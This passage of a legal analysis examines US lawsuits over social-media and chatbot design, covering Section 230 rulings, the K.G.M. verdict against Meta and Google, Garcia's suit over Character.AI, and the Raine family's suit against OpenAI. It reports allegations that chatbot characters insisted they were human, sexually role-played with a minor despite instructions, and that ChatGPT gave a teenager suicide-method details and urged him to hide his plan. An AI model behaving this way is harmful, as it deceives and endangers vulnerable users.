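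The Ninth Circuit has since moved towards that narrower reading. In 2024 it ruled on a suit against YOLO, an anonymous messaging app whose users had bullied teenagers, one of whom killed himself. The court rejected the claim that anonymity was a design defect but allowed a claim that YOLO had broken its promise to unmask and ban harassers. In 2025 it ruled for Grindr in a suit over the app's failure to keep out an underage boy, whom adult men then sexually abused (Bloomberg Government, *Social Media Jury Verdicts Ignite Internet Free Speech Debates*). The boy argued that Grindr had a duty not to match children with adults, but the court thought Grindr could meet that duty only by policing its users' communications.

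In *Doe 1 v. Twitter, Inc.* (2025), the Ninth Circuit made the same distinction within a single lawsuit. A trafficker had coerced two thirteen-year-old boys into making sexual videos that later appeared on Twitter, now X. The boys alleged that the company took nine days to remove the videos after receiving a report. The court barred their claim that Twitter's search tools and other features amplified such videos, because that claim concerned how the company published them. But it allowed a claim that Twitter had made the videos too hard to report, since a company can build a better reporting tool without removing any post. It also allowed a negligence claim that Twitter had failed to promptly notify the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children once it knew about the videos, a duty that federal law imposes separately from any decision about what to publish.

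The woman suing xAI objects both to how Grok made the picture of her and to how hard it was to get X to remove it. The Twitter ruling would help her challenge a bad complaints system, but it would help her argue that X should have removed the picture sooner only if she can persuade the court that a picture Grok made and posted is the company's own content.

### The federal order, feature by feature

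Gonzalez Rogers applied these precedents to hundreds of suits in which young people claimed that Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube had addicted them or exposed them to predators. The companies wanted her to dismiss everything under Section 230, which the claimants wanted her to ignore. She considered each alleged defect separately, asking whether the companies could fix it without changing how they published other people's content.

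| Alleged defect | Does Section 230 bar the claim? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weak parental controls and no notice to parents | No | Companies can inform parents without touching any post |
| No option for users to limit their own time | No | Users may choose to see less, but the company can still publish everything |
| Obstacles to deleting an account | No | Closing an account is not publishing |
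| Weak age verification | No | Companies could use the results to alert parents |
| Poor tools for reporting child abuse material | No | A company can respond to a report without removing the post |
| Appearance-altering filters, and no labels on filtered pictures | No | Children may suffer harm from seeing their own altered faces, even if they post nothing |
| Timing of notifications about the company's own content, such as awards | No | The company created the content |
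| No default time limits, or blocks at night and in school hours | Yes | The company would have to publish less |
| Endless feeds and autoplay | Yes | The company would have to publish less |
| Showing minors' locations | Yes | Users supply the locations |
| Recommending minors' accounts to adults | Yes | A user's profile is third-party content |
| Short or disappearing posts, and private messages | Yes | Length, duration and audience are publishing decisions |
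| Timing of notifications about other users' posts | Yes | Alerting users to a post is part of publishing it |
| Algorithms that maximise engagement | Yes | Choosing what to show is publishing, whatever the motive |

The order is inconsistent about default time limits, which Gonzalez Rogers first ruled out and later listed among the surviving defects. She also dismissed, on First Amendment grounds, the claim about the companies' own notifications.

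The claimants had argued that the algorithms were different because the companies had built them to hold children's attention, not to convey information. Gonzalez Rogers replied that most websites publish things to keep people interested, so a profit motive could not remove Section 230's protection. The claimants could therefore no longer challenge the design of the features at the centre of their theory. But she let all their claims about missing warnings proceed, partly because the companies had not specifically argued against them. Under her reasoning, the claimants could sue over a missing warning even where Section 230 protected the feature itself.

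### The Los Angeles verdict

California's state courts are handling a parallel group of cases. Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees them in Los Angeles, allowed claims over infinite scroll in October 2023. She stood by that view in *P.F. v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Los Angeles Superior Court, 2025), when the companies tried to end the case of a young woman called K.G.M. before trial. Meta argued that infinite scroll had merely led her to watch other people's content. Kuhl answered that a feature could itself cause harm by driving a user to keep watching, even if the content was also harmful. K.G.M. had testified that infinite scroll harmed her and that YouTube's autoplay contributed to her addiction, so a jury had to decide what had caused her injuries. Meta could still argue at trial that the content was to blame.

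TikTok and Snap settled before trial. Kuhl told jurors that they could hold Meta and Google liable only for harm from the "design or operation" of the platforms, according to AEI's *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling*.

On March 25, 2026, the jury answered yes to all seven questions on the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026). Two of them were about design. They asked whether Meta had been negligent in designing or operating Instagram, and whether its negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. The other five were about warnings:

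- whether Meta knew, or should have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to a minor using it in a reasonably foreseeable way
- whether Meta knew, or should have known, that users would not realise the danger
- whether it failed to warn them adequately
- whether a reasonable company would have warned them
- whether the lack of a warning was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.

The jury also found YouTube negligent, on a matching form. Jurors set K.G.M.'s compensation at $3 million and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to Google, as the Daily Journal reported in *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million*. They found that both companies had acted with malice, and they added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against Google. The jury voted ten to two on negligent design.

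K.G.M.'s remaining claims were for negligence, so the form had no question about whether Instagram was a defective product. It also had no question about which feature had harmed her, which could become a problem on appeal. If a higher court decides that Section 230 protects infinite scroll, nobody can tell whether the jury would have found the design negligent without it. The separate findings about warnings may be easier to defend.

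In May, Meta asked Kuhl to throw out the verdict, arguing that K.G.M. was addicted to third-party content, not to the platforms (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). Kuhl refused on June 9 and again rejected the Section 230 defence (Insurance Journal, *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case*, 2026). Both companies filed notices of appeal in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

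Meta also failed to get an early appeal in the federal cases, which by then numbered in the thousands. It argued that Section 230 gave it immunity from being sued, so it should be able to appeal before a final judgment. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument on August 10 in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). The court held that the statute is a defence to liability, which a company can raise on appeal after losing. The judges did not decide whether Gonzalez Rogers had applied the statute correctly. If a trial judge in the western states rejects an AI developer's Section 230 defence, the developer will likewise usually have to go through discovery, and perhaps a trial, before an appeals court considers the point.

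### Discord and the case for calling design editorial

Less than a month after the verdict, a federal court in Ohio took a much broader view of the statute. The plaintiff in *Jane Doe v. Discord* said that sexual predators had used Discord, a messaging service, to exploit her. She claimed that Discord had a duty to design its features more safely, and objected to its unsupervised private messages, weak parental controls, lack of phone-number checks and default settings that let strangers contact children.

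The court dismissed her case on April 20, 2026. Goldman's *Section 230 Helps Discord Defeat "Defective Design" Claims Regarding Sexual Predation* quotes the court's reasoning that each proposed change amounted to a duty to "monitor, screen, and block" messages, and that Discord had supplied only neutral tools for sending them. The court treated the claims about missing warnings as complaints about moderation too. It also refused to treat Discord's general aim of being safe for minors as a specific promise.

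The facts explain part of the difference from Los Angeles. K.G.M. blamed her own compulsive use, whereas the Discord claimant blamed people who had sent her messages. Gonzalez Rogers had also barred claims about private messaging and about introducing children to adults, but she had allowed claims about parental controls and missing warnings. The Ohio court did not allow those claims, and an appeals court would have to resolve that disagreement.

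Goldman thinks the Ohio court was right. He told Scientific American, in *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*, that any line between content and the decisions involved in "gathering, organizing and disseminating" it is illusory. He warned that if claimants can avoid the statute by attacking the design, they will always do so. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) similarly argues that the design is harmless without the content. Its example is an Instagram on which every video shows paint drying. Nobody would become addicted to it, even with the same infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications.

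Kuhl replied that Section 230 does not bar a claim merely because the injury would not have happened without third-party content. The model in *Internet Brands* would not have met her attackers without the website, but her claim still survived. Product liability law has similar cases, such as Erling Larsen's claim over a steering column that injured him only when his Corvair crashed.

The paint-drying example therefore does not prove that the content is legally to blame. Goldman's argument is stronger when the only remedy is to show users fewer posts or different ones. An endless feed is a way of presenting posts, and a company can end it only by publishing less in one sitting, as Gonzalez Rogers held. Her treatment of feeds seems easier to reconcile with the appellate rulings than Kuhl's. Goldman's argument is weaker for features such as the speed filter, which the company built and could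 remove without affecting anyone's posts.

### Who is the author of a model's output?

In all these cases, the company could point to another person who had written the message or recorded the video, which a developer whose model composes the output may be unable to do. Section 230 protects only against liability for information from "another" provider, and a developer that is responsible even "in part" for creating an answer or a picture is a provider of it. Gonzalez Rogers drew this distinction between the awards that Snap sent its users and their friends' posts. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that AI-written text goes beyond selecting other people's content and so falls outside the statute's protection, though the court decided that case without interpreting Section 230.

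Developers can answer that the user supplies the request and often the unlawful idea. If someone asks a chatbot to write that a neighbour is a thief, the accusation comes from the user, and the chatbot resembles the open comment box on Roommates.com. Developers can also point out that a model learns from text and pictures that other people made, and that the statute covers providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", which fairly describes a chatbot summarising web pages.

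The last of these arguments is weaker than it looks because, as Gonzalez Rogers pointed out, performing those activities makes a company eligible for the defence but does not protect its own content. The argument from training data would also excuse human writers, who learn from other people's work but are still responsible for what they write. The user's role is a better defence, but its strength depends on what the user contributed. A chatbot that quotes a web page word for word is passing on someone else's information. In the Grok case, neither the claimant nor the user who allegedly asked for the change made the image of her in a bikini. If her account is true, Grok created the part that harmed her, which is hard to describe as neutral assistance.

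The answer may also differ between the original picture and copies of it. If other users copied Grok's image and posted it, X could still invoke Section 230 for hosting their posts, because a company can be a content provider for one item and only a host for another. For the original image, xAI would need to show that the user, not Grok, was responsible for what made it unlawful. If it cannot, the claimant can sue over the picture itself and does not need the design theory to get past Section 230. She would still need evidence about the design to prove that xAI was negligent or that Grok was defective.

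## Character.AI and the first ruling on a chatbot's design, 2024 to January 2026

Megan Garcia sued over her son's conversations on Character.AI, an app whose own model generates nearly everything its characters say. Her case led to the first American ruling on whether a chatbot's design can make its developer liable. The defendants argued mainly that the app was a service and not a product, and that the Constitution protected its output as speech. Section 230 played no part in the ruling.

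### What Garcia alleged

Character.AI lets people chat with characters, some based on celebrities or fictional figures and many created by other users. Sewell Setzer III of Orlando began using it in April 2023, two weeks after he turned 14. According to his mother's *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship, Negligence, Filial Loss of Consortium* (2024), he became withdrawn, quit a school basketball team and started paying $9.99 a month for the premium version. His parents sent him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and advised him to spend less time on social media. In February 2024 they took away his phone. Five days later he found it and wrote to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones* that he would come home to her. The character's reply encouraged him, and he died by suicide moments later.

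Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the app, in a Florida federal court on October 22, 2024. She also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, their former employer Google, and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Her allegations never went to trial.

Much of Garcia's case concerned how human the characters seemed. They stuttered and wrote "Uhm", and the screen showed the three dots that normally mean someone is typing. When asked, many insisted they were real people. Garcia argued that none of this was necessary, and that the company could have stopped characters from saying "I" or telling personal anecdotes at little or no extra production cost. That argument probably understates the drawbacks of these changes, because a risk-utility test also counts what users would lose, and many presumably came for lifelike characters. She also proposed limiting sexual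 material to adults, which would have left the adult product unchanged.

Garcia alleged that characters had engaged in sexual role-play with Sewell even though he had mentioned his age in chats. Until mid-2024 the company rated the app as suitable for children of 12 and over, and it did not ask users to confirm that they were adults. In June 2024 a tester working for Garcia opened an account as a 13-year-old and created a character whose written instructions said she would never kiss or be sexual with anyone. After a few exchanges the character "kissed" the tester. Another test character, instructed never to tell a story, told one as soon as the tester asked.

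Those instructions work much like a system prompt, except that a user wrote them. Garcia used the tests to show that the company controlled the characters, which would help her if the company blamed whoever created Sewell's Daenerys. But if the model ignored a written instruction against sexual content, the company could argue that a better system prompt would not have protected Sewell either. Garcia would then have to rely on other safeguards, such as different training or a filter.

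Garcia pleaded strict liability for defective design and failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death, unjust enrichment, violation of Florida's consumer-protection statute and intentional infliction of emotional distress. She also pleaded negligence per se, which treats the violation of certain protective laws as negligence in itself.

### How far the app is a product

Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of these claims proceed in her *Order* (2025), filed on May 21. At that stage she had to take Garcia's factual allegations as true.

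The company argued that its app was a service, as OpenAI has since argued about ChatGPT. Florida follows section 402A, the older American rule on strict liability, which does not define a product and gives only tangible examples such as a car and a chair. Conway found a useful precedent in a 2022 Florida trial court ruling on Lyft, in which a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the company's app had distracted the driver. The court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app, not the ideas it conveyed. Other courts had refused to treat the content of violent video games, *Dungeons & Dragons* books or the mushroom guide in *Winter* as a product.

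Garcia objected to the sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide, which Conway regarded as content. Garcia also objected to the lack of age checks and reporting tools, the programmed human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent material, which Conway regarded as design choices. Conway held that the app was a product for claims that "arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app".

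Lawyers have often described the ruling more broadly. Morrison Foerster wrote in a headline that software had gained "new status" as a product, and Keenan and colleagues emphasise that Conway rejected a categorical argument about software. Garcia's own lawyers, in the Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), said the core issue was whether the language model behind the characters was a defective product. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* reads the ruling more narrowly, and Conway's wording supports that reading. She rejected the argument that a chatbot app can never be a product, without holding that whatever a language model writes is one.

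### Whether the output is speech

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech barred every claim. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. She compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge, on its customers' behalf, a ban on sales to young men.

The company still had to show that the output was speech. It compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway found the comparison insufficient. The Supreme Court had protected games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, she reasoned, and the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech".

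Conway drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about social media moderation. Barrett reasoned that if a platform's owners write an algorithm to remove posts that support a particular position, the algorithm carries out their expressive choice. But if they ask an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the model determines which posts are hateful, it is less clear that any human has made such a choice. Conway thought Character.AI's output was more like the second case, so she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage.

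That left the company free to raise the point again with more evidence, so the headline of Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) makes the ruling sound more final than it was. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls Conway's analysis "cursory", and the criticism has some merit. Conway accepted that the company could rely on the rights of the people reading the output, but then asked whether a human had made an expressive choice in producing it. That question is about the speaker, and readers can get ideas from a text however it was produced.

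### An age check, a sentence and an instruction

Conway herself put the missing age check on the app side of her line. The company could add one without changing what the characters write. According to a complaint by the Kentucky Attorney General, the company was due to remove open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 2025, so some restriction by age was evidently feasible. Garcia would still have had to prove that a check would have made a difference to Sewell. A minimum age of 13 would have let him in, and by her account he once opened a new email account to get back onto the app.

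In one of its last messages, the Daenerys character asked Sewell to "come home to me as soon as possible". Under Conway's ruling, a product claim cannot rest on a particular sentence like this one, because the objection is to what the words conveyed. The sentence would be harmless in most romantic stories, but it was dangerous here because of who was reading it and what he had written before. Garcia could still use it as evidence of a design defect, namely that the app had no means of responding when a child who had talked about suicide returned to the subject. Conway's limit applies only to product liability, so it does not stop Garcia from relying on the sentence in her negligence claim, though the company could raise free speech there too.

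An instruction to stay in character is much harder to classify as design or expression. Suppose a company's system prompt tells every character never to admit to being an AI. In some ways this is clearly design, since the company writes the instruction once, applies it to every conversation and can quickly delete it. Conway also counted programmed human mannerisms as design, even though a mannerism such as "Uhm" reaches the user as text. But the instruction affects only what the characters say, so the company could compare it to a director's note to an actor. A judge who accepted that comparison would probably treat the instruction as expression.

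Proving that the company chose the instruction deliberately could also backfire. Conway doubted that the output was speech partly because she could not see a human's expressive choice behind it. Stronger proof that staff wrote an instruction to give the characters a certain personality would make it easier for the company to argue that the Constitution protects that personality as the staff's expressive choice.

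Whether a claim concerns design or expression probably depends on what the claimant wants changed. An exception to the instruction for users who mention suicide looks like design, because it would work the same way in any story. But if she says the characters should have been less romantic, or should have talked about death differently, she is objecting to expression.

Conway's reasoning somewhat weakens her own distinction between a chatbot's design and its words. She let the product claims proceed because the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". A claimant could say that about almost any sentence a chatbot writes, since each one depends on the company's training and instructions. On a social platform, a judge can separate the feed from the posts that other people put in it. Design and words are harder to separate in a chatbot because the developer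 supplies both.

### Duty, foreseeability and the remaining claims

Under Florida law, a defendant is not liable for another person's suicide unless it owed that person a duty. Custody and control can create that duty, as when a hospital confines a patient. Garcia conceded that the company never had physical custody of Sewell but argued that its control over the app was enough. Conway found that she had cited no authority for that argument.

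Conway instead based the duty on *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), in which the Florida Supreme Court held that a duty arises whenever someone's activity creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk" of harming others. The defendant must also be in a position to control the risk. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew of the dangers, partly because Google researchers had warned that people would read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. Conway concluded that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app to the public and had a duty to reduce it or make sure others took sufficient precautions.

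This test favors claimants because it concerns whether a general kind of danger was foreseeable, not whether one boy's death was. Most developers of popular chatbots have published warnings about their models' risks, so they would struggle to argue that those risks were unforeseeable. But Conway did not decide whether the company had been careless, or whether a court should treat the suicide as a superseding cause.

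On warnings, the founders argued that Garcia had to show a history of monitoring her son's technology or reading the warnings that come with software. Conway knew of no such requirement and found it enough that Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the danger.

The negligence per se claim relied on a Florida statute against simulating sexual activity online for a child under 16. It survived largely because neither side had properly argued whether the written exchanges counted as simulated sexual activity. The consumer-protection claim survived because Garcia had alleged that characters insisted they were real and that Sewell believed them. Conway also allowed the unjust enrichment claim over Sewell's subscription fees and personal data. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because Florida courts typically require offensive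 physical contact and the company had not directed its conduct at Garcia herself.

### Google as a component supplier

Google objected that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Garcia answered that Google had supplied a component. Under the *Restatement (Third)* rule that Conway applied, a component maker is liable if its part was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the finished product and that integration created the defect that caused the harm. For example, a company that sells sound bolts to a truck maker is not liable for the truck's bad design merely because it sold the bolts.

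Shazeer and De Freitas had worked at Google on LaMDA, an earlier conversational model that Google declined to release at the time, citing its safety and fairness policies. Conway accepted Google's argument that it would not be a component supplier if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had invented and first built the model underlying Character.AI, and had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development.

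Garcia pointed to a May 2023 partnership as evidence of participation. Under it, Google supplied cloud computing and specialised chips, without which she said the app "wouldn't be a product". Conway accepted this at the pleading stage. She contrasted it with an earlier case in which designing car seats together with Saturn was not enough to make a company a substantial participant in integrating them into the car. Garcia identified the human-like nature of the model itself as the defect, so on this issue Conway treated the way the model writes as a possible product defect.

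The ruling seems weakest where it relies on Google's supply of computing power. Many businesses could not run without a cloud provider, but that alone is little evidence of who designed their products. Google's $2.7 billion licensing deal with Character Technologies cannot have contributed to the death, because the companies announced it in August 2024, just over five months afterwards. The allegation that Google built the underlying model is much more important, but Garcia would have had to prove it.

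The same rule could apply to a developer that rents its model to other businesses through an API. Offering standard API access would probably not count as substantial participation, though the developer could still be liable if the model itself was defective. Adapting the model for a particular customer, or writing that customer's system prompt, would look more like participation. The rule could discourage developers from helping their customers with safety, unless courts treat that help as evidence of reasonable care.

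Conway also let Garcia proceed with her claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies' wrongdoing. Such a claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Conway found that internal Google reports on LaMDA's dangers could support an inference of knowledge. On substantial help, she distinguished a 2023 Supreme Court decision in favour of Twitter because Twitter's services had been open to everyone, whereas Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs.

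### The settlement and the order's influence

Garcia gained access to evidence after her case survived the motion. That September, she told a Senate subcommittee that her lawyers had reviewed messages her son wrote in the minutes before he died, but that she had not been allowed to read them because the company claimed them as trade secrets (Garcia, 2025, *Testimony of Megan Garcia*). The founders had meanwhile renewed their argument that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them, as Conway had allowed them to do after some discovery.

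On January 7, 2026, the parties told the court they had reached a "mediated settlement in principle" (AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026)). Google and both founders joined the agreement, and the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. The court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)). The parties did not make the terms public.

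The final dismissal came on October 15, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a survey published by the app company Veisund. Three days earlier, Character Technologies had entered bankruptcy and begun looking for a buyer (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

Because the case settled, no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's distinction between the app and its expression. Her reasoning on products and duty may still persuade other judges. Her ruling gives them less guidance on speech because she declined to decide that question.

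In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman predicted that the order would encourage more suits and warned that early wins like this one might give claimants false hope. As of October 25, 2026, Moen had found no other substantive ruling among the federal chatbot-harm cases and state attorneys general's suits in the survey. Moen had also found no court that had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

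## ChatGPT's written rules as evidence, August 2025 to December 2026

Megan Garcia had to infer much of Character.AI's design from how its characters behaved. The parents of Adam Raine had more evidence because OpenAI publishes rules for how ChatGPT should behave. In their lawsuit, they treat successive versions of those rules as a record of design decisions.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. He had begun using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court in August 2025. Their lawyers at Edelson PC allege in the *First Amended Complaint* that Adam came to treat ChatGPT as his closest confidant, and that it sometimes gave him crisis resources and at other times gave him detailed information about suicide methods. They also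 allege that when he wrote that he wanted someone to find evidence of his plan and stop him, ChatGPT urged him to keep the evidence hidden. OpenAI says the family quoted his chats selectively.

### From haste to intent

In their original complaint, the Raines mainly alleged that OpenAI had rushed out GPT-4o, the model Adam used, at the expense of safety (Los Angeles Times, 2025). They wanted OpenAI to verify users' ages, require parental consent for minors and automatically end conversations about suicide methods.

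On October 22, 2025, the family added the allegation that OpenAI had twice deliberately removed safeguards to keep users engaged. *News Alert* (2025), a summary issued for the family, presented this as a shift from "reckless indifference to intentional misconduct".

None of the main claims requires intent. The Raines plead strict liability and negligence, each for both design and warnings. They also bring claims for wrongful death, for Adam's own losses and under California's unfair competition law. Intent matters mostly for punitive damages, which they seek by arguing that OpenAI consciously disregarded the safety of minors. If the rules don't prove that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards, the family could lose those damages and still win the case.

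### What the rules required

The family compares three texts: a set of guidelines from July 2022, which the amended complaint reproduces in part; the first draft of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024); and the revision that OpenAI (2025) published two months before Adam died.

| Version | Requests for harmful content | Users in distress |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm | Nothing specific in the passage the family reproduces |
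| May 8, 2024 | "must not encourage or enable self-harm" (a rule that users cannot override) | Encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, and "not change or quit the conversation" (a default) |
| February 12, 2025 | The same ban at the same rank, plus a duty to advise immediate help if the user is in imminent danger | "Gently encourage" them to consider support "when appropriate", and "never change or quit the conversation" (a default) |

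The family reads the 2022 guidelines as requiring ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide, but the text is narrower. It would cover a request for methods, but would not clearly cover a teenager's remark that life seemed meaningless. OpenAI also seems to have written it for the people who prepared training examples, since it assigns the task to "you" and the refusal to "the Assistant".

The May 2024 draft introduced an instruction for ChatGPT to stay with users in distress. The draft's ban on enabling self-harm is a fixed rule, while the instruction to stay is only a default, and the sentence after that instruction refers the reader back to the ban. This counts against the family's claim that continued engagement became "the primary directive". OpenAI wrote that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", though parts of it came from older training documents. GPT-4o came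 out five days later, so the draft itself is unlikely to have shaped the model at launch.

The family says that in February 2025 OpenAI took self-harm off its list of "disallowed content" and merely told ChatGPT to "take extra care". The new list did omit self-harm, and OpenAI placed the self-harm ban under a heading about taking extra care in risky situations. But the May 2024 draft had no list by that name, and the ban kept its wording and rank, so *News Alert* is wrong to describe the ban as downgraded. The family also contrasts the treatment of suicide with OpenAI's firm refusals over copyright, but both rules have the same top level of authority in the February text.

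The Raines have a better argument about tone. In May 2024 OpenAI told the model to encourage distressed users to seek support. By February 2025 it told the model to do so gently, and only when appropriate. It listed one reply as a violation because the chatbot says it is not a therapist, encourages the user to find one and gives a crisis line number. In September 2025 a group of clinicians recommended a fairly similar reply in an open letter that the Raines cite. They wanted ChatGPT to say immediately that it was not human and could not provide the support the user needed, then refer the user to a trusted person or a crisis line. A jury could conclude that OpenAI had put warmth ahead of safety here. However, OpenAI's approved reply to a suicidal user also included emergency and crisis numbers, so the jury would probably need expert evidence on which reply works better.

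Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, told TIME that OpenAI had given its model a "contradictory rule" to keep the conversation going without encouraging self-harm. The two instructions are compatible as written. In OpenAI's February example, the chatbot refuses a request for methods, gives a crisis number and offers to keep listening. If the instructions did conflict, the ban on encouraging self-harm would take priority because it ranks higher. But a model that has learned to be warm and persistent may keep acting that way when it should refuse. The family would need OpenAI's training records to show that this happened.

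The dates weaken a related allegation. The family argues that the rushed launch of GPT-4o produced a rule against asking users to clarify their intent, which kept ChatGPT from finding out whether a question was really about suicide. But the May 2024 draft encouraged clarifying questions when a request was markedly unclear. The rule the family objects to is in the February 2025 version, in a passage about illicit behaviour. Under that rule, the model should assume good intentions only if no other rule forbids the answer, and the self-harm rule would forbid it in this case.

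The February revision is also hard to connect to Adam's death. *News Alert* reports that 1.6% of his chats contained self-harm language in January, 11% in March and 17% in April, while the number of chats rose from a few dozen a day to 300. Those increases are consistent with both the family's theory and a worsening illness. The family itself says ChatGPT had begun giving Adam technical details about methods by January, before the revision. OpenAI also warned in the February text that its models did "not yet fully reflect" the rules, so the publication date does not show when ChatGPT's behaviour changed.

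The rules are stronger evidence of negligence than of intent. OpenAI had named "providing self-harm instructions" as a way its models could cause harm, and OpenAI (2025) repeated this warning in the version of the rules dated the day Adam died. It had also forbidden its models to give such instructions and written a sample refusal. If ChatGPT gave them to Adam anyway, the family can argue that OpenAI foresaw the danger, knew what a safer answer looked like and sold a product that did not reliably give it. The family can make this argument without showing that OpenAI weakened its rules.

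### Memory, flattery and testing

The Raines also challenge design choices outside the Model Spec's rules on self-harm. One is ChatGPT's memory, which carried details from earlier conversations into later ones. OpenAI turned it on by default, and Adam left it on. It allegedly recorded that he was 16 and had called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline". Memory is useful to a student, so a jury might not fault the feature itself. The family's stronger argument is that OpenAI used this information to personalise replies but not to protect him.

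On flattery, the family quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". The admission concerned an update OpenAI released in late April 2025, about two weeks after Adam died, so it is weak evidence about the version he used.

The family also alleges that OpenAI could have ended the conversations automatically, as they say it does when users ask for copyrighted text. Their examples show only that ChatGPT refuses particular requests. It declined to reproduce a book, and it declined to draw a public figure for Adam but offered to help with something else. Users would lose little if ChatGPT refused to describe suicide methods. Ending the conversation is a more doubtful remedy because it might leave a suicidal person alone when they most need help, and a court applying a risk-utility test would have to weigh that danger too.

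Altman allegedly moved the launch of GPT-4o up to May 13, 2024, a day before a Google event, and overruled staff who wanted more time to test the model for ways it could cause harm. The family cites reports that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. Some of this evidence comes from the team that assesses catastrophic risks, whose work has little to do with a teenager in distress. OpenAI also had eleven months after the launch to find and fix the problem, so the rushed week matters less than what the company learned later.

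The test results OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025 are more damaging. GPT-4o had scored 100% at handling requests for self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests, but 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation. The Raines infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts before launching it. On the day they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" in long conversations, and said it had learned this "over time". Testing whole conversations seems an obvious precaution for a product that people use that way, but the family must still prove what OpenAI knew, or should have known, before April 2025.

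### What the moderation figures can prove

OpenAI's moderation system scores messages for the probability that they involve self-harm and other kinds of sensitive content. According to the family's original complaint, as reported by Fortune (2025), Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and the system flagged 377 messages for self-harm. According to the amended complaint, 181 of those messages scored above 50% confidence and 23 scored above 90%. Flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April.

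The number of times ChatGPT mentioned suicide proves little alone, since a reply that urges someone to call a suicide hotline also counts. The flags matter more because they suggest that OpenAI had a working detector and did not connect it to any effective response. If every score above 90% had triggered an intervention, OpenAI would have intervened 23 times.

The detector scored Adam's final photograph, which showed his preparations, at 0% for self-harm risk. A system that assessed each image separately would have missed the danger, so the family argues that OpenAI should have assessed whole conversations.

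The source of these figures is in some doubt. The Raines describe them as records that OpenAI's systems made in real time. But the family had most of them before discovery could begin, and OpenAI offers its moderation tool to outside developers, so the family's lawyers may have run Adam's messages through it after his death. If they did, the scores would prove only what OpenAI could have detected, while scores from the time would help prove what it actually knew.

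### OpenAI's answer

In its court response on November 25, 2025, OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. The company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT about significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, that went back several years before he first used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reported that he had also written that he repeatedly reached out to people he trusted in the weeks before he died.

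OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) added that the family's excerpts needed more context and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. By December 17, the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

OpenAI also attributed any harm, at least in part, to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, in a passage quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. It pointed out that its terms prohibit asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm. It also relied on a clause limiting its liability, under which users agree not to treat the output as their only source of truth or factual information.

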